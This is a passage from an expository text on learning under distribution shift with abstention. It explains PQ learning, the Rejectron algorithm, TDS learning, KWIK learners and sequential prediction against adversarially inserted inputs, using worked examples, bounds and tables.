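Even when the test inputs come from P, the unanimity rule can leave almost every input unanswered on a problem as simple as learning an interval. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by allowing a few errors and letting the learner see a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to answer.

In the *PQ learning* model, the learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, which can be any distribution. It outputs a hypothesis h and a set of inputs on which to use it, and it abstains on all other inputs. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, two rates add up to at most ε: the share of inputs from Q that it answers wrongly and the share of inputs from P on which it abstains. The definition doesn't limit abstention under Q, because the learner should abstain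 on the whole batch if it lies entirely in a blind spot.

Some applications already process their inputs in batches. Even a website that must classify images immediately could run the method each night on that day's images and send the ones it abstains on to human reviewers. The method also suits inputs that nobody is allowed to label, such as private messages on a platform whose training data are all public.

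### Why the learner needs the test inputs

Suppose the true rule is an interval, and all 10,000 training inputs have label 0. These inputs divide the line into 10,001 gaps. The true interval must lie inside one of these gaps, but any gap is possible.

Without test inputs, the learner has to choose where to answer 0 and where to abstain using only the training examples. If it abstains in nearly every gap, it abstains on nearly every input from P. If it answers 0 in a gap, the true interval may fill that gap and all the test inputs may fall there, making every answer wrong. The training examples look the same whether or not the interval fills the gap, so no learner can use them alone to keep both the error rate on test inputs and the abstention rate on P low.

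With a batch of 10,000 test inputs, the learner can count how many fall in each gap. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest abstaining in any gap that contains more than k of them and answering 0 everywhere else. Since the true interval lies inside one gap, the learner makes at most k errors, which is 3% of the batch for k = 300. At most 33 gaps can hold more than 300 test inputs, and the largest gap typically has a probability of about 0.001 under P, so the rate of false abstentions is at most about 3.3%.

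If the test inputs come from P, each gap holds about one of them, and the learner answers the whole batch. If the test inputs all fall in one gap, the learner abstains on all of them. An adversary could prevent abstention by spreading the test inputs thinly across the gaps, but then few would fall in the gap that contains the true interval.

### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, does the same for any hypothesis class:

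1. Choose a point estimate h by ERM on the training examples. At first, the set of inputs to answer contains every input.
2. Search for a hypothesis c that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with h on as many test inputs in the set as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, remove every input on which c and h differ from the set, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop. Answer with h on the inputs still in the set, and abstain on the rest.

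Rejectron combines the two approaches by answering with a point estimate, h, and using other consistent hypotheses to find where the training examples fail to support those answers. Unlike the unanimity rule, it abstains only where a single alternative disagrees with h on many test inputs.

In the cut-off problem with examples at 0.2 and 0.7, suppose h is the cut-off at 0.45. A batch of 100 test inputs has 3 between 0.2 and 0.45, 30 between 0.45 and 0.7, and the rest below 0.2 or above 0.7. With ε = 5%, Rejectron first finds the cut-off at 0.7, which disagrees with h on 30 inputs, so it declines to answer between 0.45 and 0.7. No consistent cut-off then disagrees with h on more than 3 of the remaining inputs, which is under 5% of the batch, so Rejectron ends its search.

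| Method | Inputs answered | Wrong answers at worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 100 | 30 |
| Rejectron with ε = 5% | 70 | 3 |
| Unanimity rule | 67 | 0 |

ERM and the unanimity rule are the two extremes of Rejectron. At ε = 1, Rejectron never removes any test inputs, so it answers as ERM does. If ε is below 1/n, it keeps removing test inputs until no consistent hypothesis disagrees with h on any that remain, which gives the unanimity rule on the batch.

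Rejectron can carry out the search in step 2 with one run of ERM. It builds a data set with n + 1 copies of each training example and one copy of each remaining test input, labelled with the opposite of h's prediction. One mistake on a training input adds more to the error count than mistakes on all n test inputs, so ERM returns a hypothesis that fits every training example and, among those, disagrees with h on the most test inputs. The unanimity check from earlier needs a separate training run for every test input. Rejectron removes more than a share ε of the batch in every round, so it finishes in fewer than 1/ε rounds, or fewer than 20 for ε = 5%.

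### The guarantee and its proof

The guarantee covers an adversary with a great deal of information. The learner first chooses h, and nature draws n fresh inputs from P. The adversary then looks at the training examples, the fresh inputs, h, the true rule and the algorithm, and replaces as many of the fresh inputs as they like with anything at all. Rejectron sees only the resulting batch. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the adversary does, Rejectron errs on at most a share ε of the batch, and its final set excludes at most a share ε of the original fresh inputs, where

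ε = √(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

The limit on errors does not depend on chance. The true rule fits the training examples, so it is always one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on inputs still in the set that made up more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with h on all of them, and Rejectron would not have stopped.

Rejectron makes few false abstentions because the training inputs and the fresh inputs both come from P. Every alternative c agrees with h on the training inputs, so Rejectron never abstains on them. The abstention region is very unlikely to contain many fresh inputs but no training inputs.

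To see how large, pool the 2n inputs and split them at random into two halves. If a region contains at least βn of the pooled inputs, the probability that they all land in the test half is at most 2^(−βn). After T rounds, h and the T alternatives determine the abstention region, and they can label the pooled inputs in at most about (2n)^(d(T+1)) ways. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of false abstentions is at most

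β = (d(T + 1) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n.

Since T is below 1/ε, β is of order d/(εn), ignoring logarithmic factors. Lowering ε reduces errors but allows more rounds, and each extra round can add false abstentions. The two limits are equal when ε is about √(d/n), which is why the guarantee contains a square root.

A user who cares more about one of the two rates can set ε differently. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million training examples, the limits are:

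| Errors, as a share of the batch | False abstentions |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 42% |
| 1% | 4.2% |
| 2% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 0.4% |

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for future inputs from Q that are not in the batch. With

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n,

the rate of false abstentions is at most ε* and the error rate on Q is at most 2ε*. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 0.29 at n = 10,000 and 0.034 at n = 1,000,000. The limit on errors is therefore 57% with 10,000 examples, which is worse than tossing a coin, and 6.8% with a million. Actual performance can be much better. For intervals, where d = 2, the formula limits false abstentions to 13% and errors to 26% at n = 10,000, while counting test inputs in each gap gave about 3% for both.

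One run can also limit the error rate on several test distributions. The user mixes equal numbers of inputs from P and from k test distributions into one batch. Each source makes up 1/(k + 1) of the mixture, so an error rate of ε/(k + 1) on the mixture means an error rate of at most ε on each source.

### Why the square root is unavoidable

In general, no PQ learner can match the d/n error that a point estimate achieves when there is no shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every d there is a class with VC dimension d, and a pair of distributions, for which the sum of the two rates is on average at least a constant times √(d/n).

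For example, let n = 10,000, and suppose that 100 rare inputs each have probability 1/10,000 under P, while Q is uniform over those 100. The true rule gives label 1 to one rare input and label 0 to everything else. On average, about 37 of the rare inputs will be missing from the training set. If the one with label 1 is among them, the learner can answer 0 on all 37 and be wrong on 1% of inputs from Q, or abstain on all 37, which means abstaining on 0.37% of inputs from P. If the test inputs came from P, answering 0 everywhere would give an error of only 0.01%.

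More unlabelled test inputs would not help in this example, because they would only confirm that Q is uniform over the rare inputs. But a small batch can hurt. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, against an adversary, the training set and the test batch must each contain at least on the order of d/ε² inputs.

### A low error rate can hide low precision

PQ learning counts errors as a share of all test inputs, including those the learner rejects. If a learner answers 10% of a batch and has an error rate of 5%, half of its answers are therefore wrong. An adversary can try to cause this by filling most of the batch with inputs that the learner is bound to reject.

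Precision is at least 1 minus the error rate divided by coverage, so the guarantee weakens as coverage falls. The user can detect this because coverage on the batch is visible. With an error rate of at most 2%, precision is at least 97.5% at 80% coverage, but only at least 80% at 10% coverage. Guaranteeing 95% precision at 10% coverage would require an error rate of at most 0.5%. In the example with a million training examples, this stricter error limit raises the limit on false abstentions to 8.4%.

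The limit on false abstentions is an average over P, so a learner can meet a 2% limit while abstaining on every member of a group that makes up 2% of the population. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstaining at different rates for different groups can be harmful. Where the training data leave out part of the population, they recommend collecting more representative data, even if it costs more.

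### Tests on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simple version of their approach on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. The training set had 7,000 images of each of eight lower-case letters. Each of the two test sets had 48,000 images, half of them new images of the same letters. In one test set, an adversary made the other half by taking one misclassified image of each letter and producing 3,000 copies, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 out of 256 levels of brightness. In the other test set, the other half was capital versions of the letters.

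The experiment used *URejectron*, a variant that ignores the training labels, so it can work with any classifier. The full version searches for two hypotheses that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. It has similar guarantees, but it needs a more powerful form of ERM and may abstain unnecessarily. The experiment used a single round, which amounted to training one classifier to tell training images from test images and abstaining on images that looked too much like test images.

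The base classifiers, a random forest and a small neural network, had error rates of 3.6% and 1.3% on ordinary letters. With a suitable threshold for abstaining, the method had few false abstentions and few errors among its answers on both test sets. Goldwasser and colleagues plot these results as curves without listing the values. They do list figures for SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from the training distribution alone:

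| Test inputs | Abstention rate | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Half capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Half near-copies of errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

The last error rate probably refers to the near-copies alone. It cannot describe the whole test set, because even if SelectiveNet had answered every near-copy wrongly, those images would make up only about 66% of its answers.

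SelectiveNet's success on capitals shows that a learner can sometimes handle a shift without seeing the test inputs. The near-copies are different because each looks like an ordinary letter, and only their number is suspicious. They were also easy to detect, because there were thousands of almost identical images. In general, telling training inputs from test inputs is not enough. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a dense cluster of test inputs that no straight boundary separates from the training inputs, but that Rejectron would still reject.

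### A fixed cost for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade replace the two rates with a single loss. As in Chow's rule, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a smaller loss, α. Their algorithm, *min-max abstention*, assigns each test input a probability of abstaining. The worst-case loss of an assignment is the highest average loss it could have on the batch if the true rule were any of the consistent hypotheses. The algorithm chooses the assignment that minimizes this worst-case loss. It can do so because the worst case depends only on the training examples, the unlabelled batch and the hypothesis class, all of which the learner has.

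In the interval problem, suppose there are 10,000 training inputs, all labelled 0, and α = 0.1. If the test inputs come from P, the fullest gap between training inputs typically contains about a dozen of the 10,000 test inputs. The loss is then at most about 0.001 per input for answering 0 everywhere and 0.1 for abstaining everywhere, so the algorithm answers. If all the test inputs fall in one gap, answering 0 could give a loss of 1 per input, so the algorithm abstains.

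Kalai and Kanade prove that the average cost is at most

α × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

For d = 10, the second term is about 3% at n = 10,000 and 0.04% at n = 1,000,000. If P and Q are the same, the first term is 0 and the bound is of the same order as the bound for ERM. If 10% of the test inputs are in blind spots and the rest are distributed as in training, the first term is 0.1α. A learner that knew exactly which inputs were in the blind spots would incur the same loss by abstaining on them.

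The lower bound of order √(d/n) does not apply to this loss, because the bound counts abstentions on inputs from P, while Kalai and Kanade count only abstentions on test inputs. They show that their guarantee implies limits like those in PQ learning, but that such limits do not imply their guarantee. Their bound holds on average over random samples. A bound that holds with high probability must allow extra loss of order α/√n, because the number of test inputs in blind spots varies from sample to sample. The user also has to decide how much loss to assign to an abstention, which may be easy if abstaining means paying a person to check an image and hard if it means delaying a diagnosis.

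### Why the search is hard to compute

Both algorithms rely on exact ERM for artificial data sets with reversed labels. Usually no hypothesis fits such a data set perfectly, which makes ERM much harder. For example, a *halfspace* is a rule that gives label 1 on one side of a flat boundary and label 0 on the other. Checking whether some consistent halfspace gives a particular test input the opposite label is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Rejectron needs the consistent halfspace that reverses as many test inputs as possible, so it must also work out which ones to reverse together.

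A different algorithm cannot avoid the difficulty entirely. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021), Kalai and Kanade proved that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to *reliable agnostic learning*. "Agnostic" means that no hypothesis needs to fit the data perfectly, and "reliable" means that one kind of mistake must be very rare. For example, a spam filter might have to let nearly every genuine message through and still catch almost as much spam as the best filter in the class that never blocks a genuine message. Rejectron's search has the same form, with training inputs in place of genuine messages and test inputs in place of spam.

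Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that reliable agnostic learning is easier than agnostic learning in general but can still be hard for simple classes. One such class is *conjunctions*, which give label 1 when every feature on some list is present. An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would yield an efficient ordinary learner for rules that combine many such lists with "or". Whether those combined rules can be learned efficiently is a long-standing open problem.

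### Accepting or rejecting the whole batch

In 2024, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed a model that seems to require less of the learner. In *testable learning with distribution shift*, or *TDS learning*, the learner either accepts the whole batch of test inputs and outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε on Q, or rejects the whole batch. It must accept with high probability if Q equals P.

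A PQ learner can easily decide whether to accept a whole batch. It runs as usual and rejects the batch if it abstains on more than a small share of the test inputs. If the test distribution Q equals the training distribution P, that share is small, because the learner rarely abstains on inputs from P. If it accepts the batch, its hypothesis can be wrong only on the few inputs where it abstained and the few it answered incorrectly.

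Klivans and colleagues prove the converse by turning any efficient TDS learner into an efficient PQ learner, so the two models are equivalent when the learner must work for every training distribution. If the TDS learner accepts, its hypothesis satisfies the PQ requirements without abstentions. If it rejects, the rejection contains information about how the two distributions differ.

Suppose the learner uses 1,000 test inputs and accepts 99% of the time if they come from P but 49% of the time if they come from Q. If we start with 1,000 inputs from P and replace them one at a time with inputs from Q, the acceptance rate falls by 50 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by at least 0.05 points. If we keep the other 999 inputs fixed at that step, the learner's decision becomes a very weak test of whether the remaining input came from P or Q.

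The PQ learner uses this test to divide the inputs into two groups, one slightly richer in inputs from P. It then runs the TDS learner on each group and, where that learner rejects, divides the group again. Many weak tests together make a strong one, as in *boosting*, a standard way to combine weak classifiers. The process ends with three kinds of region:

| Region | What the PQ learner does | Why this is safe |
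| --- | --- | --- |
| The TDS learner accepts | Uses that learner's hypothesis | The hypothesis has low error on test inputs there |
| Almost all inputs come from Q | Abstains | Few inputs from P fall there |
| Almost all inputs come from P | Gives any answer | Few test inputs fall there |

The conversion takes polynomial time but is impractical. The number of successive divisions can grow with the square of the number of examples the TDS learner uses. For 1,000 examples and ε = 1%, the upper limit is more than four million divisions.

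The proof matters mainly because it transfers hardness results from PQ learning to TDS learning. TDS learning of halfspaces with error ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. No known polynomial-time algorithm learns intersections of even two halfspaces for arbitrary distributions. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no such algorithm exists when the number of halfspaces can grow polynomially with the dimension. By contrast, ordinary learning of a single halfspace from correctly labelled examples takes only polynomial time.

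The equivalence may fail if the training inputs must follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian, because the conversion runs the TDS learner on separate regions, and a Gaussian restricted to one region is no longer Gaussian. An efficient learner for Gaussian inputs therefore doesn't contradict the hardness result.

### Making the problem easier with Gaussian training inputs

Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) present learners that take a batch of unlabelled test inputs and accept a few errors to answer more of them, in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*. They assume that the training inputs follow a known distribution, usually a Gaussian, and make no assumption about the test inputs.

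If the true halfspace has its boundary through the centre of the Gaussian, the learner doesn't need the test inputs. It estimates the boundary from the training examples and abstains on any input that two boundaries close to its estimate would classify differently. Such inputs are rare under the Gaussian.

If the boundary lies 5 standard deviations from the centre, only about 3 in 10 million training inputs fall beyond it. The training labels are then almost certainly all the same, so the learner cannot tell in which direction the boundary lies. As in the interval problem, the learner needs the test inputs to see whether many of them fall where training inputs almost never do.

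Goel and colleagues' algorithm looks for outliers among the test inputs. In one dimension, for example, the average square of an input from a standard Gaussian is 1. If 90% of the test inputs follow that Gaussian and 10% equal 10, the average square rises to 10.9. Almost no Gaussian inputs are more than 5 units from the centre, so the learner can abstain beyond that distance with hardly any false abstentions. In many dimensions, the algorithm searches for a polynomial of limited degree whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than on the training distribution. It abstains where the polynomial's square is very large, and repeats until it finds no such polynomial.

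After this, the average square of any such polynomial on the remaining test inputs is at most a fixed multiple of its average square on the training distribution. Suppose the learner predicts labels with a polynomial fitted to the training examples, and another polynomial closely approximates the true rule. The squared difference between the two is small on average in training, so it is also small on average on the test inputs that the learner answers.

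For halfspaces in m dimensions with correct labels, the running time is m^(O(log(1/ε))), where O hides a constant factor in the exponent. The best earlier PQ learners for this problem took time exponential in a power of m. For decision trees with s leaves on uniformly random yes-or-no features, the running time is m^(O(log(s/ε))). These times are polynomial for any fixed ε, but the exponent grows as ε shrinks.

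The same method improves TDS learning. Earlier TDS learners could reject a whole batch because of a shift far smaller than ε in total variation distance. Goel and colleagues' *tolerant* learners must accept if the distance is at most a constant times ε, so they no longer reject a whole batch because of a few strange inputs.

### Making the problem easier with label queries

Klivans and colleagues avoid assumptions about the training distribution by letting the learner request additional labels, for any inputs it constructs, before it sees any test inputs. The learner can then PQ-learn halfspaces in polynomial time.

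To simplify, suppose the boundary passes through the origin. The learner requests labels for random Gaussian inputs, multiplies each input by its label (+1 or −1), and averages the results. This average is perpendicular to the boundary, with a small error that shrinks with more queries. The learner can then answer correctly on all inputs far enough from its estimated boundary and abstain on the rest.

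Many training inputs may lie very close to the true boundary, so the learner would abstain on too many of them. To prevent this, it first stretches and rotates the space with a *Forster transform*, which guarantees that a sizeable fraction of the inputs end up far from the boundary. After covering those, it repeats the process on the rest. In m dimensions, each round covers at least 1/(4m) of the remaining training inputs. With m = 10, about 210 rounds are enough to cover all but 0.5% of the training inputs.

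The result is stronger than PQ learning requires. With high probability, every answer is correct and the learner rarely abstains on inputs from P, without ever seeing a test input. This is close to what Rivest and Sloan asked for in 1988. However, someone must be able to label whatever input the learner constructs. A random list of pixel values doesn't look like an X-ray, so a radiologist could not say whether it is abnormal. The queries may also need to be far from the data, since earlier work proved an exponential lower bound for learners whose queries must stay inside a ball of limited size.

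### An error standard when no rule is perfect

Nearly all the guarantees above assume realizability, and they weaken when the labels are noisy. It is then unclear what error a learner should aim for, because the test labels are hidden. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposes a standard that doesn't involve the test labels.

For each hypothesis f in the class, we subtract the share of training examples that f gets wrong from the share of test inputs on which h and f disagree. The *shift multiaccuracy error* of h is the largest such difference. If it is 1%, h disagrees on at most 3% of test inputs with any hypothesis that has 2% training error, and on at most 11% with any that has 10% training error.

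A bound on shift multiaccuracy error extends Rejectron's stopping condition. If the labels are correct, every hypothesis in the consistent set has zero training error, so a shift multiaccuracy error of at most ε means that none of them disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. Stavropoulos also compares h with hypotheses that make some training errors, and allows more disagreement with the less accurate ones.

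The test error of h is at most its shift multiaccuracy error plus the lowest combined training and test error of any single hypothesis. If one hypothesis has 2% training error and 1% test error, and the shift multiaccuracy error is 1%, h has a test error of at most 4%. The usual definition of TDS learning with noise also adds the lowest training error in the class, which would give 6% if no hypothesis had a training error below 2%. Neither definition lets the learner calculate its test error, because the combined error depends on test labels that the learner doesn't have.

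To meet the standard, a TDS learner first trains h so that the condition holds on the training distribution. It then accepts the batch only if a statistical test finds that no hypothesis in the class disagrees with h noticeably more under Q than under P.

Known algorithms for halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs run in time roughly m^(1/ε²), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. Stavropoulos proves that any algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages, as many standard methods do, needs time at least about m^(1/ε). For ε = 5%, the exponent is around 400 for the known algorithms and 20 for the lower bound, so meeting the standard takes a lot of computation even when the training inputs are Gaussian.

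## Predicting one input at a time when an adversary can insert inputs

Rejectron and min-max abstention need a whole batch of test inputs before they answer any of them, but a self-driving car has to act on each input as it arrives. In *sequential prediction*, the learner receives T inputs one at a time and labels each one before it sees the correct label. Its only training data are its past inputs, so an adversary who chooses inputs attacks both training and testing.

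### Why a low VC dimension does not limit mistakes

A similar attack works against any learner that must always answer, not just the earlier one that always picked the midpoint of the disputed gap. Suppose the true cut-off is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The adversary first sends 0.5, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the cut-off, and so on. Given everything the learner has seen, each new label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the learner is wrong half the time on average, or about 500 times in 1,000 inputs. By then the gap has length 2^(−1000), but infinitely many cut-offs still fit, and the next label is as uncertain as the first.

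If the inputs were i.i.d., the number of mistakes ERM makes would grow only with the logarithm of T. The *Littlestone dimension* explains the difference, which the VC dimension can't do because cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1 in both cases. The VC dimension concerns a fixed set of inputs, but for the Littlestone dimension, each input may depend on the labels of the inputs before it. These inputs form a *mistake tree*, with an input at each fork and one branch for each label. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from root to leaf, some hypothesis gives all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree the class shatters.

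For cut-offs, we can put 0.5 at the root, 0.25 and 0.75 at the next level, and continue halving the intervals forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. If only 1,000 cut-offs were possible, the dimension would be 9, because a tree of depth 10 has 1,024 paths and each path requires a different hypothesis.

A learner can limit its mistakes to at most the Littlestone dimension. For each input, it splits the consistent set by label and predicts the label whose part has the larger dimension. The two parts can't both have the same dimension as the whole set, because joining their trees at the new input would then give a deeper tree than that dimension allows. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least 1. Conversely, an adversary who follows the tree can force a number of mistakes proportional to its depth. Goel and colleagues add that an adversary can force mistakes on a constant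 share of inputs exactly when the class contains cut-off problems of unlimited size, which makes cut-offs the typical hard case.

### Learners that know what they know

One way to handle adversarial inputs is to let the learner abstain, as in the KWIK framework from *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008). An adversary chooses the true rule and every input. The learner may return "I don't know", after which it sees the correct output, but a single inaccurate answer makes the run a failure. The learner must keep the probability of failure small and the number of abstentions below a fixed bound.

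Li and colleagues wanted such learners for programs that explore. In their example, an agent looks for the lowest-cost route through a network. The cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It takes a route that costs 13 and fits weights to the costs it observed. With these weights, it predicts that another route costs 14, so it never tries that route, which actually costs 12. A KWIK learner uses the row-space test from the semantic parsing work. One road on the untried route has features that are not a linear combination of the features of roads the agent has taken, so the learner outputs "I don't know", which gives the agent a reason to try the route.

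For a finite class H and noise-free labels, the unanimity rule is a KWIK learner. Each time it abstains, it sees the label, which rules out at least one hypothesis, so it abstains at most |H| − 1 times. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar that has, say, 20 regulars. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is also there. About a million different groups of regulars could show up on an evening, but there are only 380 ways to choose the two people, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 379 times before he can predict whether there will be a fight on any evening.

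That bound is much worse for large classes. Suppose exactly one of a million inputs has label 1. The unanimity rule must abstain on every new input until that one appears, which may take 999,999 abstentions. A learner that answers 0 until it is wrong makes only one mistake, because that mistake identifies the input with label 1.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, let the learner make up to k mistakes. Suppose k = 1 and there are a million hypotheses. If fewer than 1,000 of the remaining hypotheses give the less popular label, the learner answers with the majority. Otherwise it abstains. Every abstention removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses, and the learner can then follow the unanimity rule with fewer than 1,000 further abstentions.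 Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with two eggs can drop the first from widely spaced floors and, once it breaks, use the second to test the floors in between one by one.

In general, k mistakes bring the number of abstentions down to (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). For a million hypotheses:

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions at most |
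| --- | --- |
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

The last row is a plain majority vote, in which every mistake removes at least half of the hypotheses.

This method counts hypotheses, which is slow for large classes, but Sayedi and colleagues also give fast versions for particular classes. Suppose a message is spam if it contains at least one word from an unknown list, and there are 100 candidate words. The learner answers "spam" if the message contains a word known to be on the list, and "not spam" if all its words are known to be off the list. Otherwise, it answers "spam" if the message has two or more undecided words and abstains if it has one. Each mistake shows that at least two undecided words are off the list, and each abstention settles whether one word is on it. A learner that makes M mistakes therefore abstains at most 100 − 2M times.

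*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) extends Littlestone's measure to learners that may both err and abstain.

KWIK learning and the exchange of mistakes for abstentions both fail on cut-offs between 0 and 1, where |H| is infinite. The adversary sends midpoints as before, and each answer is wrong with probability 1/2. A learner allowed an average of 100 mistakes can therefore answer an average of only 200 midpoints, so in a run of a million it must abstain on at least 999,800 on average. No learner can do better, because the adversary controls every input and every abstention counts.

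### Charging only for abstentions on ordinary inputs

In 2023, Goel and colleagues proposed a model between the i.i.d. and the fully adversarial ones. At the start, the adversary fixes a distribution P and a true rule from the class. Before each round, the adversary decides whether to insert any input it likes or let a fresh one be drawn from P. The learner answers or abstains and then sees the correct label, but it is never told which inputs were inserted.

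We measure the learner by how many mistakes it makes on all inputs and how many false abstentions it makes, which are abstentions on inputs drawn from P. Abstaining on an inserted input adds to neither count, so inserting more inputs doesn't automatically raise either one.

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it makes sense to penalize abstention only on inputs the adversary did not insert. A processor that reaches a fork in a program can guess which way the program will go and start work early. This saves time if the guess is right and wastes time if it is wrong. If the processor waits instead, it learns which way the program goes and is no slower than a processor that never guesses. Waiting is therefore harmless when the input comes from an attacker, but on a normal workload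 it gives up the speed that guessing was meant to provide.

The unanimity rule works well for cut-offs. It makes no mistakes, and insertions don't make it abstain more on draws from P, because extra correctly labelled inputs can't enlarge the disputed gap. Over T rounds it makes at most about 2 ln T false abstentions, or about 28 for a million rounds. But for any class with an infinite star number, such as intervals, its false abstentions can grow in proportion to T.

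A learner that is willing to make a mistake can do far better on intervals. It answers 0 whenever the nearest earlier inputs on both sides have label 0. This rule is wrong at most once, because the mistake reveals a point inside the interval. After that, only the two end points are uncertain, and each can be treated as a cut-off.

### A learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs

Goel and colleagues turned this idea into a method for any class with finite VC dimension d, assuming the learner knows P. The method measures how much uncertainty would remain after each possible label. The version below comes from Blanchard and colleagues, who simplified the method and improved its bounds.

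Let V be the set of hypotheses the learner has not yet ruled out, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V can label k fresh draws from P in every possible way. For k = 1, this is the probability of the disagreement region. For k = 0, it is 1 as long as V is not empty. The learner combines these probabilities in one score,

Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + β ρ₁(V) + β² ρ₂(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V),

where β is a number the user picks, for example T. For each input x, the learner then does the following:

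1. Split V into the hypotheses that give x the label 0 and those that give it the label 1, and compute the score of each part.
2. If both scores are more than 3/4 of Θ(V), abstain.
3. Otherwise, answer with the label whose part has the higher score.
4. If the answer was wrong, remove the hypotheses that gave it.

In the cut-off problem with P uniform and T = 1,000,000, the score is 1 plus a million times the length of the disputed gap. When the adversary sends the midpoint, each half of the gap keeps about half of the score, so the learner answers and may be wrong. After 20 such mistakes, the gap is shorter than one millionth and the score is about 1.95. Each half of the gap would now leave a score of about 1.48, which is 76% of 1.95, so the learner abstains on the next midpoint. Further midpoints do no harm. Draws from P almost never fall in so short a gap, so the learner loses little by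 abstaining there.

Intervals show why the score must use pairs of inputs as well as single ones. Suppose 99 evenly spaced inputs all have label 0. Any new input could still have either label, so ρ₁ is 1. But the hypotheses in V can label two inputs in every possible way only if both fall in the same gap, so ρ₂ is 0.01. If a new input falls in the middle of a gap, label 0 would leave 99.5% of the score and label 1 would leave 0.5%. The learner therefore predicts 0, whereas the unanimity rule would abstain. If the prediction is wrong, the learner finds out which gap contains the interval.

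The bound on mistakes follows from three facts. The score starts at no more than (1 + β)^d. It never falls below 1, because the true rule always stays in V. And each mistake leaves at most 3/4 of it, because the learner chose the larger part and the truth was in the smaller one. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3),

whatever the adversary does.

Over T rounds, the learner makes at most 2T/β false abstentions on average. It abstains only if the scores of the two parts add up to more than 1.5 times Θ(V). The sum can exceed Θ(V) only because of groups of inputs that both parts can label in every way. V can then label such a group together with x in every way, so a group of k inputs that counts twice corresponds to a group of k + 1. Averaged over draws of x from P, the probability of such a group is ρ_{k+1}(V), which has β times more weight in the score than ρ_k(V).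 The average excess is therefore at most Θ(V)/β, and the probability that the excess is more than half of Θ(V) is at most 2/β in each round.

For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, setting β = T gives at most about 480 mistakes and an average of at most two false abstentions. Setting β = 100T lowers the bound on average false abstentions to 0.02 but raises the bound on mistakes to about 640. The original method of Goel and colleagues handles one value of k at a time, starting from d. Its bounds are d² ln T mistakes (about 1,380 for the same d and T) and 6d false abstentions (60). Goel and colleagues conjectured that the dependence on d could be linear, and Blanchard and colleagues proved this.

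Goel and colleagues explain why a simpler method fails, in which the learner picks a finite list of hypotheses that approximates the whole class under P and runs Littlestone's method on the list. The list is a good approximation only on draws from P, and the adversary can insert inputs on which every hypothesis in the list is wrong.

Knowing P is a strong assumption. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) points out that the learner must compute exact probabilities under P, and that estimating them in the obvious way would take T^(O(d)) samples. For d = 10 and T = one million rounds, this is on the order of 10^60 samples.

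### What it costs not to know the distribution

A learner that doesn't know P has only its past examples to rely on, and the adversary inserted some of them. Suppose the learner estimates the size of the disagreement region as the share of past inputs whose labels the other examples don't determine. The adversary can insert the same input thousands of times. Each copy determines the label of the others, so the estimated share falls towards zero even though P hasn't changed.

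Edelman and Goel proved that some loss is unavoidable even when d = 1. Their inputs are the points of a branching tree, and each hypothesis gives label 1 to the points on one path from the root to the end of a branch. In a run of a million rounds, each point has 1,000 children, and the run consists of 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. Each block contains random children of the next point on the true path, exactly one of which is also on the path. One block, chosen at random, contains draws from P, and the adversary inserted the inputs in all the other blocks.

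The learner cannot tell the blocks apart. If it answers 0 on a new child, it is wrong with probability about 1/1,000. If it abstains, the abstention counts as an error with probability 1/1,000, since only one block in 1,000 is genuine. Either way, it makes several hundred errors. A learner that knew P could answer 0 in the genuine block and abstain in the other 999 without penalty, making at most one mistake.

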